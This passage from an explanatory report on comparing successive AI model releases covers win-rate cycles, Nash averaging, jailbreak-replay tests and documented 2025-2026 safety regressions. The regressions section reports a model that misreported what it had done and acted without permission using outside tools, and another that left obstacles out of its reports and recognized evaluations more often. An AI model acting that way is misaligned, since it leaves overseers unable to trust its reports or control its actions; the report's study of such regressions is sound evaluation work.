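Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that works like a binary search. It matches a new model with opponents near its estimated strength, so joining a pool of 20 takes five pairings instead of 19. The resulting rankings were nearly as accurate as those from the full tournament. However, this method is poorly suited to finding loops. In the example, the fifth generation would probably face the third and fourth but never the first.

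The AlphaStar researchers measured forgetting by the newest version's lowest win rate against any older version. Of the tests that directly show whether a new model loses to an older one, this takes the least work, but it still needs enough comparisons. A hundred are plenty to show that a 45% win rate is far below the predicted 84%. Showing that the true rate is below 50% is harder, because even with 400 comparisons, 45% is only two standard errors below 50%.

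Testing a new model against more ancestors makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the model beats each of 20 ancestors 55% of the time and the developer runs 100 comparisons per pairing. The lowest of the 20 measured win rates will be about 46% on average, so the model will usually appear to lose to an ancestor it actually beats. The developer should therefore repeat the worst pairing on fresh prompts before concluding that the new model is weaker than that ancestor.

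Counts of three-way loops also need care, because one result can account for several loops. In the example, all three loops include the first and fifth generations, plus the second, third or fourth. If a repeat measurement put the fifth generation's win rate against the first at 51%, all three loops would disappear. The count cannot distinguish an orderly table with one surprising result from a disordered one, since deciding every pairing by coin toss would produce 2.5 loops on average, close to the three here.

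The cyclic part of the matrix, calculated as in the section on self-play, is the part that ratings cannot explain. Here it accounts for 36% of the sum of squared margins. It would account for 0.3% if the fifth generation had beaten the first 84% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pairing, sampling error would add about three percentage points, so 36% is a clear warning. But the share would still be 21% if the fifth generation had won 55% of the time against the first, and there would then be no loop. A large share means that the ratings are unreliable, and the developer has to look at the individual pairings to see whether there is a loop.

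A test that finds no cycles rules them out only among the models tested. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Before the fifth generation existed, the first lost to every other version. A developer who deleted it as obsolete would have removed the only opponent that could reveal the cycle.

### Nash averaging

Elo ratings depend on which models are in the pool, as do the average scores in the section on self-play. In the example, the fifth generation wins 62.8% of its comparisons on average and the fourth wins 61.6%. If the developer adds an exact copy of the first generation to the pool, the fourth generation's average rises to 64.7% and the fifth's falls to 59.3%. Their order by Elo rating would also reverse, although neither model has changed.

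Nash averaging, which Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids this by scoring each model against the pool's equilibrium mixture. In this pool, the mixture is 64% fifth generation, 24% first and 12% fourth. These three versions score exactly 50% against it, while the third scores 41% and the second 33%. Adding a copy of the first generation would split the original's weight between the two and leave every score unchanged. The developer can also see from the first generation's positive weight that an old version is still a relevant opponent.

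The method has drawbacks for choosing which model to release. It ranks the second generation last, even though the second beats the first, which ties for the top place. A small measurement error can also shift all the weight to one generation. If the fifth generation's measured win rate against the first were 51%, the mixture would consist entirely of the fifth. The first would then rank second, with a 49% win rate against the fifth, and the fourth would rank third, with 40%, although the fourth beats the first 77% of the time. The equilibrium also describes what the best possible opposition would play, which may be very different from what users ask for.

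### Ranking models and prompts together

Language models have another source of redundancy, because many prompts may test the same skill. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated how this can distort a series of releases. They gave each model a level in each of several skills and each prompt a set of weights on those skills. At each step, they added a model that improved enough to take the top Elo rating. Over 32 trials, the models increasingly specialized in whichever skill the prompts tested most. Adding prompts chosen for how well they separated the models made this worse.

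That failure involves no cycle. On a fixed set of prompts, each result in the simulation is the difference between two models' weighted skill totals, so a single score per model accounts for every result. A developer could therefore find no cyclic component and still be releasing models that improve in only one direction.

Liu and colleagues' remedy extends Nash averaging to a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, a second (the "king") chooses a model, and a third (the "rebel") chooses a rival model. The king scores higher when a judge prefers its model's answer, and the rebel gets the opposite score, except that it loses outright if it chooses the same model as the king. The prompt player scores higher when the two answers differ clearly in quality. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it from the equilibrium strategy. In the simulation,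 models that maximized this rating kept improving across all the skills.

The researchers then ranked 17 real language models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The equilibrium ranking was close to Elo's, with a few models moving one or two places, but it was much harder to manipulate. When the researchers added 250 repeated prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly, that model fell far in the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 such prompts. The guarantee covers only exact repeats, although near-repeats had a limited effect.

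In one version of the equilibrium, each of the three top models gained most from comparisons with members of its own family. GPT-4o, for instance, benefited from facing other GPT models, while Llama and Mistral models exposed weaknesses in all three top models. Liu and colleagues speculate that developers choose which models to release partly by how well they compare with the company's earlier or smaller ones. Such selection would produce the pattern, but they did not observe any release decisions. The judge was also one of the three top models and may have preferred its own answers.

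Game-theoretic rankings are harder to compute and interpret than Elo. A game between two players with opposed interests has a well-defined value that any equilibrium guarantees. With a third player, different equilibria can give different rankings, and Liu and colleagues found 128 equilibria in their data. They select one with a rule that ignores duplicates and favours equilibria that are less risky if other players deviate. The resulting ratings depend heavily on a small subset of prompts that separate the strongest models. Building the table took 544,000 verdicts, eight for each of 136 pairs of models on each of 500 prompts. They say the method can handle tens of thousands of prompts but only tens of models on ordinary hardware.

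A developer with only a few releases can read the full table of win rates more easily than any of these rankings. Equilibrium rankings become more useful when the pool is large and contains many near-copies, which may happen if the developer saves a model every few days.

### Replaying old attacks

Defenders never face each other, so developers usually compare them by storing old attacks and replaying them against each new model, much as biologists do in a time-shift experiment. This takes far fewer resources than training new attackers, because it needs only the attack texts and a grader to decide which attacks succeeded.

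The developer should record the result for each attack as well as the average. Suppose one release resists 950 of 1,000 stored attacks and the next resists 960. The gain of ten could mean that 30 attacks stopped working and 20 started working again, and only the 20 count as forgetting.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with GPT-5.2, reports results from a test of this kind. The test, adapted from an academic benchmark called StrongReject, inserts known jailbreaks into requests that the model should refuse. Scores were so high that OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, back to GPT-4o, consistently handled safely.

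Filtering makes the remaining examples better at separating current models, but it also makes forgetting harder to detect. The removed examples test the defences that every earlier version had. If OpenAI used only the filtered set for later releases, a model could lose one of those defences without its score falling. Running the full set occasionally would reveal such losses.

Even a complete archive can only detect lost defences. It cannot establish that a model is safe against new attacks, as the Go programs in the previous section showed.

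### Documented regressions, 2025 to 2026

On the filtered jailbreak test, GPT-5.2 Instant, the version that answers without lengthy reasoning, scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant but higher than the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant. Whether it improved therefore depends on which earlier model it is compared with. OpenAI attributes some of the errors to the grader, so the true decline from GPT-5.1 Instant may be smaller. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, did better than its predecessor on the same test.

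Jailbreak resistance also appears to have risen and then fallen during 2026. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarizes the main findings of OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance in both GPT-6.2 models and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse, which Mowshowitz says solved part of the problem. These two comparisons do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is easier or harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that would require testing both models on the same attacks.

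Between these two releases, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal, 28 September 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

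In this case, comparing GPT-6.1 with its predecessor was enough to find the problem, because OpenAI tested conduct separately from ability. An overall comparison of the two models' answers might well have favoured GPT-6.1, since users would notice a completed task more readily than an inaccurate account of how the model completed it. What a developer can find therefore depends at least as much on which qualities it tests as on how many past models it includes in the comparison.

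GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This worry is reasonable, because if models behave better when they recognize a test, a newer model that recognizes tests more often can match the older one's scores while behaving worse in ordinary use. The size of this effect can't be determined from the scores alone, and it would weaken every comparison between generations that relies on staged tests.

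### Why a regression is not evidence of a cycle

None of these cases shows a loop, because scores on a fixed test always fall into a single order. GPT-5.2 Instant, for example, scores between the two earlier Instant models. A loop requires results that depend on the opponent, as in the five-generation example.

A score that rises and then falls does not show that training is going in circles either. If scores varied at random from release to release, the middle one of any three releases would score highest or lowest two-thirds of the time. Regressions can also come from trade-offs between two goals, which can occur in a model that never trained against an earlier version. For example, a model trained to refuse fewer harmless requests may comply with more harmful ones, and a model trained to finish long tasks may stop to ask less often.

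Evidence of a cycle must show that the competition itself brought back old behaviour. For a defender, an old weakness would return after attackers stopped exploiting it, and the defence would return once they started again. The five chatbots form a loop but have not gone through a cycle. A sixth generation trained solely to beat the fifth might come to resemble the first, which already beats the fifth, and training would then have gone in a cycle.
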